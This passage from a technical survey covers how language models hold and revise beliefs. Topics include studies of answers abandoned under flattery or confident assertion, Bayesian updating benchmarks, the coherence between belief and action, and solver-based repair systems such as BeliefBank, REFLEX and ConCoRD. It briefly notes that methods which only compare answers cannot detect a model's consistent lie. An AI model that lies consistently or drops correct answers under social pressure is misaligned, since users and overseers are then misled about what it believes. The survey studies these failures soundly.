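Xu and colleagues distinguish three failures. In a Failed Stay, the model's answer goes from right to wrong although the evidence gives no reason to change it. In a Failed Update, the model does not reach the right answer after a correction. In a Failed Isolation, an irrelevant remark makes the model abandon a right answer. These remarks flatter the model, pressure it or confidently assert a wrong hypothesis, and confident assertion was the most harmful.

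Qwen2.5-7B failed 97% to 99% of the items of every kind. Qwen3.5-9B failed between 43% and 95%, depending on the task and the failure. An item counts as failed if any of three attempts goes wrong. Qwen3.5-9B's 47% rate of Failed Stay on rule discovery would correspond to a failure in about 19% of single attempts, if the attempts were independent. Larger models were tested only in a pilot, on 135 rule-discovery examples with irrelevant remarks, where the error rates were 47% for Qwen3.5-Plus, 32% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 20% for GPT-5.2.

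Telling the models how to keep track of their beliefs had mixed results. The instructions, much like a description of a TMS, told them to keep a list of valid evidence, drop any item that the host corrected, and restore hypotheses that only the dropped item had excluded. Qwen2.5-7B improved on every measure, often only slightly, while Qwen3.5-9B's rate of Failed Update on rule discovery rose from 60% to 69%.

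Reinforcement learning worked much better. Xu and colleagues rewarded each answer by its overlap with the correct set, which is the number of hypotheses in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If only the sum rule is correct and the model lists that rule and one other, the answer earns 1/2. Failure rates fell by 70.9% on average across the two smaller models, the two tasks and the three types of failure. The average fall was about 87% on the task a model had trained on and 55% on the other task, which was a similar kind of puzzle. The models also got better at ignoring irrelevant remarks, although their training included none.

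Xu and colleagues then tried steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs without changing its weights. They measured the average difference in activity between the trained and untrained models just before the answer, and added that difference to the untrained model's activity. This reduced failures by 46.1% on average, counting only cases that the untrained model had got wrong and the trained model had got right. The reduction was about 73% on rule discovery, where they had tuned the steering on the same cases they reported, and about 19% on circuits. Steering seems to partly reproduce a change that reinforcement learning made inside the model, but the evidence that one such change works across tasks is weak.

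The model's reported list of hypotheses became more consistent with the evidence in the prompt. Some of the original failures may have occurred when the model wrote the list. When Xu and colleagues asked the untrained model to rank the hypotheses, it sometimes put a correct one first and then left it out of its answer. They also warn that a model trained to ignore users' remarks might ignore legitimate feedback.

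### Evidence that changes a credence

Much evidence makes a claim more or less likely without settling it. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, test whether models adjust their credences by the right amount as such evidence arrives over several turns. They used seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In the simplest task, a model sees up to 100 flips of a coin with an unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely at the start, and h of the first t flips are heads, the correct probability of heads on the next flip is

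(1 + h) / (2 + t)

After seven heads in ten flips, the estimated probability of heads should be 8/12, or about 0.67. The models' estimates moved in the right direction, but those of smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, and those of larger models often went too far toward 0 or 1.

The larger models' error may come partly from the prompt, which told them to predict the next flip. Samanta and colleagues took the probability of the answer "heads" as the model's credence. But someone who knows that a coin lands heads two times in three should predict "heads" every time. A model that did so would look overconfident even if its credence were exactly right. Small models could also respond quite differently to the same flips depending on whether they came one per turn or all in a single prompt.

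In another task, the models saw a viewer's film ratings, inferred which of four types the viewer belonged to, and predicted a rating for a film the viewer had not yet rated. Larger models were better at identifying the type, but this did not reliably improve their predictions. Two further tasks presented the evidence through conversation with a person. When models talked with someone describing a personal dispute, they favored that person more than when they only read the same account. Conversation also made them worse at judging how urgently a patient needed care.

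Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, compared each model with its own earlier answers instead of an outside standard. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model saw some of a patient's measurements and gave a probability p₁ of diabetes. It then saw the remaining measurements, E, and gave a new probability p₂. They also asked how likely E would be if the patient had diabetes (D) and if not. By Bayes' theorem, the new probability should have been

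p₂* = P(E | D) p₁ / [P(E | D) p₁ + P(E | not D) (1 − p₁)]

where every term also takes the first measurements as known. If p₁ is 0.3, and the new measurements have probability 0.6 with diabetes and 0.2 without it, then p₂* is 0.18/0.32, or about 0.56. A model that answered 0.9 would be updating incoherently by its own lights. The average gap between p₂ and p₂* was as large as 30 percentage points. For every model except GPT-4o, the second probability predicted the actual diagnosis less well than the first, though it drew on more information.

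Pal and colleagues had the models reply with a single letter, T for diabetic or F for not, and used the letter's probability as the credence. They had tried asking for the credence in words, but the models often refused. As with the coin, the letter's probability may reflect how sure a model is of which letter to write, rather than its credence that the patient is diabetic. If more data made a model surer which letter to write, p₂ would move toward 0 or 1 and could score worse, even if the model classified patients no worse than before.

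Other results on updating are mixed. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues found in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* that larger models' updates agree more closely with the theorem. But in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, when Llama-3.1-70B played poker, it changed its beliefs about its opponent's cards by nearly the same amount whether the evidence was strong or weak.

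### Acting on a belief

Under the fuller definition, a model believes a statement only if it also relies on that statement in other tasks. Pal and colleagues tested this by asking models for credences on open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, then showing each model the market's odds and telling it to bet in line with its beliefs. A model should bet on an event if it thinks the event is more likely than the market's odds imply. No model bet on the right side more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often chose the wrong side in a majority of cases. Errors in sizing bets cannot explain this, because only the direction counted. Deference to the market's odds cannot explain it either, because moving a credence partway toward them shrinks the best bet but does not reverse it.

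The researchers also told models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether the models kept those answers. A consistent model should keep its high-credence answers more often than its others. On a scale from −1 to 1, GPT-4o scored 0.84 for this and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44. The scores depended heavily on how the researchers measured credence. On one set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 when they read credences from token probabilities and 0.64 when they sampled repeated answers. The model presumably responded to challenges in much the same way in both cases, so at least one of the two measures must be a poor guide to its credence.

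In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) use many measures of a model's credence instead of one, treating it as a hidden number that each answer reflects imperfectly. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three fields (kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments) and asked for 16 judgments or decisions about each case. They inferred one credence per case from some of the answers and used it to predict the others, which would fail if the answers had nothing in common.

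An approach like this needs a standard of rational behavior because, as Wilder argues in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, any behavior can be explained by attributing strange enough beliefs and preferences. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives two requirements. The credence should contain all the information about the outcome that the agent uses in its decisions, and a higher credence should make the matching action more likely.

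For the most capable models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra, a single credence predicted the other answers well, ranking pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time. In the best models, one plainly stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were much less predictable.

Smolin and Wilder also worded the same decision in different ways. They might tell the model to order a kidney test if the chance of disease exceeds one in three, tell it that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or offer it a bet that wins two points or loses one. All three imply a threshold of 1/3. Weaker models applied different thresholds to different wordings, and often required a higher credence to bet. These effects were largely absent in the strongest model. Pal and colleagues' results may therefore be partly due to older models and the language of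 betting, though the two studies used different questions and had no model in common.

Methods that only compare a model's answers, such as Smolin and Wilder's, cannot detect a consistent lie. A model can also give compatible answers without holding a stable belief. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) illustrates this with a game of twenty questions, in which the model has to secretly choose an object and stick to it. The model could switch objects partway through without contradicting its earlier answers.

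Smolin and Wilder found that a model's credence can also depend on how it happens to reason. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, then sampled repeated probability estimates from each line of reasoning. About half the variation in the estimates came from differences between the lines of reasoning. Two copies of one model can therefore hold different credences after reading the same evidence, and combining their answers in a test may produce a contradiction that neither copy has made.

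## How BeliefBank and REFLEX correct a model's answers with a solver

*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) was the first clear application of belief maintenance to a language model. It names de Kleer's assumption-based TMS among its predecessors and adds an explicit record of the model's beliefs, which a language model lacks. The program asks the model yes-or-no questions, stores the answers, and runs a solver that revises stored answers when they clash. The model itself receives no further training.

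### Answers and constraints with weights

A stored belief is a triple of a sentence, a label (T or F) and a weight between 0 and 1. The triple ("a poodle is a dog", T, 0.9) records that the model answered yes with confidence 0.9. A constraint links the labels of two sentences and also has a weight. For example, a constraint with weight 0.8 might require any dog to have a tail. A pair of constraints, one in each direction, prevents anything from being both a bird and a fish.

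The measure of inconsistency is

τ = violated constraints / applicable constraints

A constraint is applicable if the system believes its condition, and violated if the system believes the condition but not the conclusion. Consistency is 1 − τ, where τ is the fraction of applicable constraints that are violated. Constraints whose condition the system disbelieves aren't counted, so a system could get a good score by denying almost everything. To discourage this, Kassner and colleagues added weaker constraints that run backward. For example, if a poodle has a tail, it must be a dog, a cat or some other animal with a tail. This penalizes a system that believes a poodle has a tail but denies that it is any of these animals.

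The solver has to satisfy the constraints while keeping as many of the model's answers as it can. It therefore treats each answer as one more constraint, with the model's confidence as the penalty for flipping it. The cost of any assignment of T and F to the sentences is

cost = λ × (total confidence of the flipped answers) + (total weight of the violated constraints)

where λ sets how much the model's answers count against the constraints. Finding the cheapest assignment is a weighted MaxSAT problem, which BeliefBank gives to an existing solver called Z3.

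### Three answers about a swallow

Suppose a model answers yes when asked whether a swallow is a bird (confidence 0.9), whether it is a fish (0.6) and whether it has gills (0.7). One constraint, with weight 1.0, requires that a bird not be a fish. Another, with weight 0.8, requires that a fish have gills. For simplicity, this example sets λ to 1 and omits the backward constraints. The table gives the total penalty for each of the eight assignments. The last column is for a second model that gives the same three answers but is more confident about the fish (0.9) than about the bird (0.6).

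| Bird | Fish | Gills | Cost, first model | Cost, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| yes | yes | no | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| yes | no | no | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| no | yes | no | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| no | no | yes | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| no | no | no | 2.2 | 2.2 |

For the first model, the assignment with the lowest penalty flips "a swallow is a fish", for a penalty of 0.6. Leaving the answers unchanged has a penalty of 1.0, because a swallow would be both a bird and a fish. Flipping only the answer about gills has a penalty of 2.5, made up of 0.7 for the flip and the rest for violating both constraints. Before the repair, both constraints were applicable and one was violated, so τ was 1/2. Afterward, only the constraint on birds is applicable, and it holds, so τ is 0.

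The solver keeps the false belief about gills because neither constraint prevents a bird from having gills. For the second model, the lowest-penalty assignment flips "a swallow is a bird", so the swallow is now a fish with gills. All three stored beliefs are now false, although the model had got one of them right, and τ is again 0. The solver minimized the penalty correctly for both models. The outcomes differ only because the first model happened to be more confident in its true answer.

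BeliefBank's other mechanism, feedback, might correct the error about gills. Before asking a new question, the program adds three stored beliefs about the same animal or plant to the prompt. In an example from Kassner and colleagues, the model answers yes when asked whether a swallow has gills, but no if the prompt first states that swallows are not fish. The program can choose the three beliefs at random, or use the constraints to find those that would conflict most with a yes or no answer. Feedback can also spread mistakes. When the prompt contained an earlier wrong answer, that a poodle is not a mammal, the model no longer answered yes when asked whether a poodle is a dog.

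### What the solver and the feedback achieved

For the experiment, Kassner and colleagues took constraints about 121 general concepts from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, and removed the incorrect ones by hand. They added mutual exclusion rules between neighboring categories, which brought the total to 2,612. They then chose 85 animals and plants. For each one, they labeled by hand only the facts that no other fact implied and worked out the rest from the constraints. This produced 12,525 labeled facts.

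The model was Macaw, a question-answering system based on Google's T5, and the questions came in ten batches. The table shows the state of the store after the last batch, in percent. F1 combines the share of true statements that the system affirms with the share of affirmed statements that are true. Kassner and colleagues used it rather than accuracy because most of the statements were false, so a system that denied everything would have had high accuracy.

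| Configuration | Consistency | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 72.5 | 69.3 |
| Feedback, random beliefs | 72.3 | 77.8 |
| Feedback, relevant beliefs | 81.0 | 79.5 |
| Solver | 96.0 | 85.8 |
| Relevant feedback and solver | 97.0 | 86.6 |

The high consistency is close to guaranteed, because the solver minimizes violations of the same constraints used to compute τ. The gain of about 17 points in F1 isn't independent of the constraints either, because most of the labels came from applying them. A system that obeys the constraints will therefore tend to agree with the labels.

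Macaw's errors also suited this kind of repair. It labeled about 98% of the true statements as true, but only about 54% of its "true" labels were correct. For example, it labeled "a poodle is a bathroom" as true. Mutual exclusion rules are good at removing such errors. Macaw also labeled a pine as both a plant and a vertebrate. Rejecting "plant" would have conflicted with other answers, such as that a pine is a tree, so the solver changed the "vertebrate" label to false.

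Feedback improved the answers the model itself gave. Reminding it of random beliefs about the same animal or plant raised F1 by 8.5 points but did not change consistency. Kassner and colleagues speculated that one reason may be that a reminder such as "a swallow has wings" indicates which sense of "swallow" the question is about. The quality of the reminders also mattered. When the program drew relevant reminders from a complete set of the model's unaided answers, F1 reached only 74.5. The gradual version did better, presumably because earlier feedback had already improved the answers it used as reminders.

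The solver also introduced errors. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it also answered that rats have tails and catch mice. Several weak constraints linked these features to being a cat. Together they outweighed Macaw's answer and a strong constraint against a rat being a cat, so the solver flipped the answer.

### How REFLEX gets its constraints from the model

BeliefBank works only where someone has written the constraints in advance. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, removed this requirement with REFLEX, which gets both the constraints and the beliefs from the model.

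The REFLEX paper uses the example of a multiple-choice question about which animal gives live birth, a giraffe or a spider. REFLEX turns each option into a statement. The model labels both statements true and assigns higher confidence to the one about the spider. REFLEX then prompts the model for premises that would together entail each statement, a procedure called backward chaining. For the giraffe, the model generates "mammals give live birth" and "a giraffe is a mammal". REFLEX repeats this for each premise, up to a depth of five.

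REFLEX asks the model whether each premise it generated is true and whether the premises really imply the conclusion, and uses the model's confidence in its answers as weights for the solver. These checks are needed because a model can generate a premise and then answer that it is false when asked directly. They can also reveal a gap in the model's reasoning. In one case, the model answered that heating ice will melt it, that melting ice will result in a puddle, and that these two statements imply that heating ice will leave a puddle, but it also answered that the conclusion was false.

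REFLEX also adds two kinds of constraint without consulting the model. For each statement, it generates the negation and adds a link that penalizes giving both the same label. It also sets an infinite penalty for rejecting every answer option and a finite penalty for accepting more than one. In the question about live birth, the model had affirmed both that spiders give live birth and that they do not. The solver rejected the first claim, which left the giraffe as the answer.

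The graph for one question has over 350 nodes on average and about 80 constraints. RC2, an exact solver, finds the assignment with the lowest total penalty in under a millisecond. Building the graph takes far longer because each call to the model takes about two seconds. Making the calls one after another takes several minutes, while making as many as possible in parallel takes about ten seconds.

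Kassner and colleagues tested Entailer on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Entailer has 11 billion parameters and can both answer questions and generate premises. The following results are in percent.

| Dataset | Questions | Consistency, model alone | Consistency, REFLEX | Accuracy, model alone | Accuracy, REFLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 339 | 87.0 | 96.1 | 79.4 | 79.9 |
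| OBQA | 500 | 88.2 | 95.9 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| QuaRTz | 784 | 85.7 | 96.6 | 80.2 | 80.0 |

Consistency rose by 8 to 11 points, while accuracy changed by one point at most. The links between statements and their negations contributed most to the gain in consistency. Removing them lowered consistency on a development set from 96.1% to 90.4%, while removing the generated rules lowered it to 93.8%. Much of the improvement therefore came from stopping the system from affirming both a statement and its negation, the simplest kind of contradiction.

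### Why consistency rose but accuracy did not

Part of the explanation is that consistency covers every rule in a graph of hundreds of statements, while accuracy depends only on the chosen answer. The solver can fix many contradictions deep in the graph without changing that answer. Even without the solver, the model could still answer correctly despite the most obvious conflict, affirming two options, because its answer was the one with the higher confidence.

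The source of the constraints probably matters more. In BeliefBank, people had checked the constraints, so enforcing them added outside knowledge. In REFLEX, the model supplies the beliefs, the rules and the weights. If it is confidently wrong about a subject, the solver will adjust its other beliefs to fit. In one question, the model correctly denied that river deltas are a type of water reservoir that could always provide fresh water. But it strongly believed that a delta is a kind of reservoir and that a reservoir could always provide fresh water, so the solver flipped the correct denial. In the question about heating ice, the same kind of reasoning corrected a false denial. Across the three datasets, these gains and losses almost canceled out.

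Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong. In about 30%, the graph lacked a rule needed for the right answer. For example, when asked which organ a human cannot survive losing, REFLEX chose a lung because the graph had no rule stating that people have two lungs. False beliefs that the solver failed to correct accounted for another 30%, and bad rules for about 10%. In one bad rule, the model reasoned that some people don't mind not moving for an hour, that breathing is a kind of movement, and that some people therefore don't mind not breathing for an hour. Most of the other causes they identified were ambiguous wording and questions with more than one defensible answer.

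### What serves as a justification and as entrenchment

A constraint whose condition the system believes is BeliefBank's closest equivalent to a justification in a TMS. REFLEX's generated rules are closer still, since several premises jointly support one conclusion, and a user can read the graph to see why the system gave its answer. But constraints work in both directions, unlike justifications. The rule that birds are not fish counts against "a swallow is a fish" if the system is sure that a swallow is a bird, and against "a swallow is a bird" if it is sure that a swallow is a fish. Doyle's TMS also has a rule against circular support, which both BeliefBank and REFLEX lack.

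Both systems also have to label every sentence true or false, whereas under Doyle's TMS or AGM contraction an agent can give up a belief without adopting its opposite. BeliefBank can drop the belief that a swallow is a fish only by labeling it false. Like a TMS, BeliefBank can restore a belief it has rejected. Without feedback, the solver starts again from the model's original answers after each batch, so later answers can undo an earlier flip.

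In AGM terms, the solver performs something like consolidation, the repair of an inconsistent belief base. It does not satisfy the Success postulate, because it can flip the model's latest answer as easily as its first. In one small test, however, Kassner and colleagues let a person correct the wrong beliefs in BeliefBank, six on average, after the first batch. This raised final consistency and F1 by two points each, beyond the direct effect of the corrections.

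The model's confidence takes the place of entrenchment, but unlike entrenchment, confidences add up. Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Lang and Schiex (2013), in *Penalty logic and its link with Dempster-Shafer theory*, study a logic with the same kind of cost function, in which each formula carries a penalty for giving it up. They contrast it with systems of priority levels, where no number of violations at a lower level can outweigh a single violation at a higher one. Darwiche and Marquis, in *Compilation of Propositional Weighted Bases*, give the example of two formulas of weight 5, which together outweigh one of weight 9, and a few weak constraints changed the answer from rat to cat in the same way.

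The second swallow model shows the same effect if it labels "a swallow has gills" false, with confidence 0.7, instead of true. Its strongest belief is still "a swallow is a fish", at 0.9. A strict ranking would keep that belief and flip the two weaker ones. But flipping both would incur a penalty of 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3, so the solver flips "a swallow is a fish" instead, for a penalty of 0.9. Adding the confidences gives the correct answer here, though a strict ranking might have done better in the rat example.

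Addition also makes the result depend on how the store is written. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues point out that giving up a formula listed twice carries twice the penalty. If the store contained both "a swallow is a fish" and "swallows are fish", with a constraint to keep the two labels the same, the error would be twice as hard to remove. AGM's belief sets do not have this problem, because listing a sentence twice does not change a set.

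REFLEX makes it harder for many weak beliefs to outweigh a strong one by rescaling each confidence c in a statement to e^(9(c − 1)). A confidence of 0.9 becomes about 0.41 and one of 0.6 becomes about 0.03, so it would take 15 beliefs held at 0.6 to outweigh one held at 0.9. This brings the weights closer to a ranking, but it also makes a confidently held false belief very hard to correct, as with the river deltas.

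### Whose beliefs the solver repairs

Neither system changes the model's weights. After BeliefBank marks "a swallow is a fish" as false, Macaw will still answer that a swallow is a fish unless the prompt includes a reminder. Feedback supplies that reminder, but its effect lasts only while the reminder is there. If a model's beliefs are the answers it gives when asked directly, they are as inconsistent as before. The repaired beliefs belong to the whole system of model, store and solver, which is how Kassner and colleagues describe them.

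A REFLEX graph accurately shows how the system reached its answer, because the solver used the beliefs and rules in the graph. Kassner and colleagues do not claim that it also shows how the model reasons internally. Like any method that only compares a model's answers, the solver cannot detect a lie that is consistent with the model's other answers. When the solver overrules a sincere answer, the system asserts something that the model would deny.

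A REFLEX graph also covers only one question, so the graphs for two questions about the same subject can each be consistent but contradict each other. Kassner and colleagues suggested keeping one graph across many questions and passing the repaired beliefs back to the model by further training or model editing, but they did neither.

### What later systems kept and dropped

Some later systems keep the stored beliefs but not the solver. Cochinescu (2026), in *Truth for Believable AI*, gave a small model a permanent store that records the confidence and source of each belief, along with a log of revisions. Instead of using a solver, the system follows a simple rule and accepts a user's correction if its confidence in the stored belief is below 0.75 or if a collection of documents supports the correction. When users corrected a belief in the store, the system accepted 44% of true corrections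 and 15% of false ones. Unlike some newer forms of agent memory, the store doesn't record which beliefs depend on which.

*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) keeps the solver but drops the confidences. A model answers several questions about one set of premises, saying whether each statement is entailed, contradicted or unknown. A program translates each answer into logic, and a solver checks whether all the answers so far can be true together with the premises. If they can't, the solver identifies a group of conflicting answers, and the model proposes a repair. The program prefers repairs that withdraw the fewest earlier answers. This is a form of minimal change, but it reverses AGM's Success postulate, because the newest answer is the first to be withdrawn. Allowing the answer "unknown" also restores the option of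 suspending judgment.

On five open models, including DeepSeek-R1, the share of question sets with no contradiction rose from 46–56% to 88–94%. The models did not achieve this by answering "unknown" more often. Accuracy was one point higher than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and one point lower than with a majority vote over 20 attempts at each question. The majority vote left contradictions in at least 37% of the sets. As with REFLEX, the solver improved consistency much more than accuracy.

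Most of BeliefBank's constraints link only two sentences, so they can miss conflicts that involve three or more. For example, any two of the claims "Ann is taller than Ben", "Ben is taller than Carl" and "Carl is taller than Ann" can be true together, but all three cannot. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) describes a system, QXR, that needs no written constraints. QXR uses a language model to check whether a whole group of claims is consistent. If it isn't, QXR divides the group repeatedly to find a minimal conflict, an inconsistent set of claims that becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. In de Kleer's terms, this is a minimal nogood. Finding a conflict of k claims among N takes on the order of k log N checks. QXR then deletes a small set of claims that includes at least one from each conflict it has found.

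He et al. compared QXR with asking a model directly for the largest consistent subset of about 30 claims. On sets made from the fact-checking dataset VitaminC, Claude Opus 4.6 on its own kept 57% of the claims it should have kept, and with QXR it kept 97%. On an easier dataset, the same model did slightly better without QXR. These scores do not measure whether the system kept the true claims, because when two claims contradicted each other, deleting either counted as correct. QXR weights all claims equally when choosing which to delete, although He et al. suggest using different weights. They also warn that automatic deletion may suppress a correct minority view.

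Two systems from 2022, ConCoRD and maieutic prompting, kept the MaxSAT step but changed the source of the constraints. ConCoRD got them from an entailment model, and maieutic prompting got them from generated explanations. Weighted MaxSAT has since been used with language models in other ways. In *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (2026), for example, the weights represent a user's preferences instead of a model's confidence.

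Another line of work changes the model itself. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) trains a model on BeliefBank's facts and constraints, with no separate store to correct. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (2024) starts from seed texts. The model generates statements that each text implies or contradicts, then trains on the results.

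## How ConCoRD and LoCo-LMs build logical constraints into decoding and training

BeliefBank and REFLEX collect a model's answers and then correct the collection. Logical constraints can also act during training or during decoding, the step that turns a model's probabilities into text. During decoding, they can apply to each token as the model writes it, to the choice among complete candidate answers to one question, or to the choice of answers to several questions at once.

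### What a ban on tokens can control

At every step, a language model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability. Token-level constrained decoding sets the probabilities of forbidden tokens to zero and rescales the rest so that they sum to 1. For example, if a program accepts only "yes" or "no" and the model gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, rescaling raises these to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and 0.1/0.4 = 0.25.

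Banning tokens during decoding is very effective at controlling the form of an answer. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, asked a small version of Llama 2 for yes-or-no judgments, and 1,441 of its 2,635 answers were neither. Banning every token except "yes" and "no" would have prevented all of these failures, but not contradictions. The model could still answer "yes" to both "Is a swallow a bird?" and "Is a swallow a fish?", because each answer is permissible on its own.

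Banning particular words does not work well either, because the same word can make one sentence false and another true. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "airplane", which is a false ending for "A computer is an" and a true one for "A computer is not an". A small model gave the word a probability of 0.00003 in the false sentence and 0.0055 in the true one. Both are low because the probability is spread over many possible next words, so a rule that blocked every token below 1% would block the true sentence too. A model can also express a banned claim in other words, for instance by calling a swallow a gilled swimmer.

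More elaborate methods account for later tokens when choosing the current one. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (Dickens, Pryor and colleagues, 2024) describes one of them, GeLaTo, which samples each token from a distribution that combines the language model with a second probabilistic model that encodes the constraint. But someone still has to state the constraint in terms of tokens, which is easy for "use these three words" and very hard for "do not contradict your previous answer". It is easier to let the model finish its answers and then compare their meanings.

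### How ConCoRD chooses answers together

*Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) takes this approach with a system called ConCoRD. The constraints come from a natural language inference (NLI) model, which judges whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither, so nobody has to write them by hand. ConCoRD also does not train the model that answers the questions.

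The answering model produces a few candidate answers to each question, each with a probability. A small converter model turns each question-answer pair into a statement, such as "Kabul is the capital of Afghanistan". The NLI model then predicts the relation between each pair of statements, in both orders, and ConCoRD discards any relation predicted with too little confidence.

ConCoRD scores every way of choosing one answer per question. A chosen answer with probability p multiplies the score by p/(1 − p). A violated relation multiplies it by 1 − r, where r is the NLI model's confidence in that relation. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of weights, which a weighted MaxSAT solver can maximize.

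Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with a model that names Tbilisi as the capital of both Afghanistan and Georgia. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model assigns probabilities of 0.6 to Tbilisi and 0.4 to Kabul for Afghanistan, and 0.8 to Tbilisi and 0.2 to Atlanta for Georgia. The NLI model assigns a 90% probability that Tbilisi cannot be the capital of both.

| Afghanistan | Georgia | Score |
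|---|---|---|
| Tbilisi | Tbilisi | 1.5 × 4 × 0.1 = 0.60 |
| Kabul | Tbilisi | 0.67 × 4 = 2.67 |
| Tbilisi | Atlanta | 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.38 |
| Kabul | Atlanta | 0.67 × 0.25 = 0.17 |

The best pair of answers is Kabul and Tbilisi, so the more confident answer about Georgia corrects the less confident one about Afghanistan. Another setting, tuned on separate questions, determines how much weight the answering model gets relative to the NLI model.

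Mitchell and colleagues tested ConCoRD on three tasks. The first used BeliefBank's yes-or-no questions about animals and plants. The second used ConVQA, which has groups of related questions about a picture, such as what color a horse is and whether it is brown. The third used Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. The scores are F1 or accuracy in percent, and the last column shows what the system would score if it always picked the best candidate.

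| Task | Answering model | Alone | ConCoRD | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeliefBank | Macaw-Large | 83.1 | 91.4 | – |
| BeliefBank | Macaw-3B | 85.5 | 93.1 | – |
| ConVQA | LXMERT | 65.6 | 70.6 | 82.4 |
| ConVQA | ViLT | 78.4 | 80.4 | 88.2 |
| Natural Questions | T5-3B | 33.2 | 35.1 | 42.3 |

On BeliefBank, consistency also rose, from 83.5% to 92.0% for the smaller Macaw model and from 87.1% to 94.7% for the larger. This is better evidence than the high consistency of BeliefBank's own solver, which enforced the same constraints used to measure consistency, whereas ConCoRD had no access to them. When Mitchell and colleagues replaced the NLI model's judgments with the hand-written constraints, F1 was lower, at 86.2% and 90.5%.

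On ConVQA, ConCoRD raised "perfect consistency", the share of question groups in which every answer is right, by five to six points. But this is really a stricter measure of accuracy, since a group of wrong answers scores nothing even if they are consistent with each other.

In the Natural Questions test, ConCoRD took one question at a time, along with a sentence from a reference document that it had to treat as true, and chose among four candidate answers. When asked for Australia's first capital, the model's top answer was Canberra. Given a sentence stating that Melbourne was the initial capital, ConCoRD chose Melbourne, another of the four candidates. This resembles AGM revision, in which the agent always accepts the new information. The gains were less than two points, and ConCoRD can only choose answers the model has already proposed.

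### When the inference model is wrong

On all three tasks, close to three in ten of ConCoRD's changes made answers worse. With Macaw-3B on BeliefBank, it made 723 good changes and 277 bad ones. The counts were 576 and 238 for LXMERT on ConVQA, and 168 and 69 for T5-3B on Natural Questions.

Conflicting answers stay if the NLI model misses a contradiction, and if it wrongly reports one, the solver penalizes two compatible answers and may replace a correct one. In one ConVQA example, the converter produced a bad statement, so the NLI model found nothing that could have corrected the answer. Some bad changes would happen even with a perfect NLI model. In another example, the answering model assigned such high confidence to a wrong answer that ConCoRD changed a correct one to match it.

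Like most of BeliefBank's constraints, ConCoRD's relations link only two statements at a time. In Mitchell and colleagues' opening example, a Macaw model answers yes when asked whether a sparrow is a bird and whether a bird has feet, but no when asked whether a sparrow has feet. No two of these answers conflict on their own, so ConCoRD can detect the inconsistency only if the NLI model already treats "a bird has feet" as entailing "a sparrow has feet", which requires the same knowledge that Macaw failed to apply.

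Entailments cause a subtler error. The rule "if a sparrow is a bird, it has feet" holds if a sparrow has feet or if a sparrow is not a bird. Suppose "a sparrow is a bird" entails ten statements, and the model wrongly denies one of them. Keeping the belief violates one entailment and rejecting it violates none, so a single mistake gives the solver a reason to reject a true belief.

To correct this, Mitchell and colleagues multiply the score by √(1 − r) for each entailment whose premise is denied, instead of leaving it unchanged. If r is 0.9, keeping the belief about the sparrow multiplies the score by 0.1, whereas rejecting it multiplies the score by about 0.32 for each of the ten entailments, or 0.00001 in total. The correction raised F1 for Macaw-3B from 88.6% to 93.1% and helped in five of the six model combinations they tried.

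### Maieutic prompting and case files

*Maieutic Prompting* (Jung, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar solver on one question at a time. It prompts GPT-3 to explain why a statement might be true and why it might be false. For example, GPT-3 explained that "War cannot have a tie" is true because a war always has a victor and a loser. The program accepts an explanation as reliable if the model gives opposite verdicts on it and on its negation. Otherwise, the program prompts the model to explain the explanation, and it discards branches that never reach a reliable statement. A MaxSAT solver then uses relations from an NLI model to find the verdicts that best fit together. On three sets of commonsense statements, accuracy rose from 54–60% with ordinary prompts to 70–85%. But the model writes explanations for both answers whichever it favors, so they don't show why it answered as it did.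 Related questions can still receive conflicting answers.

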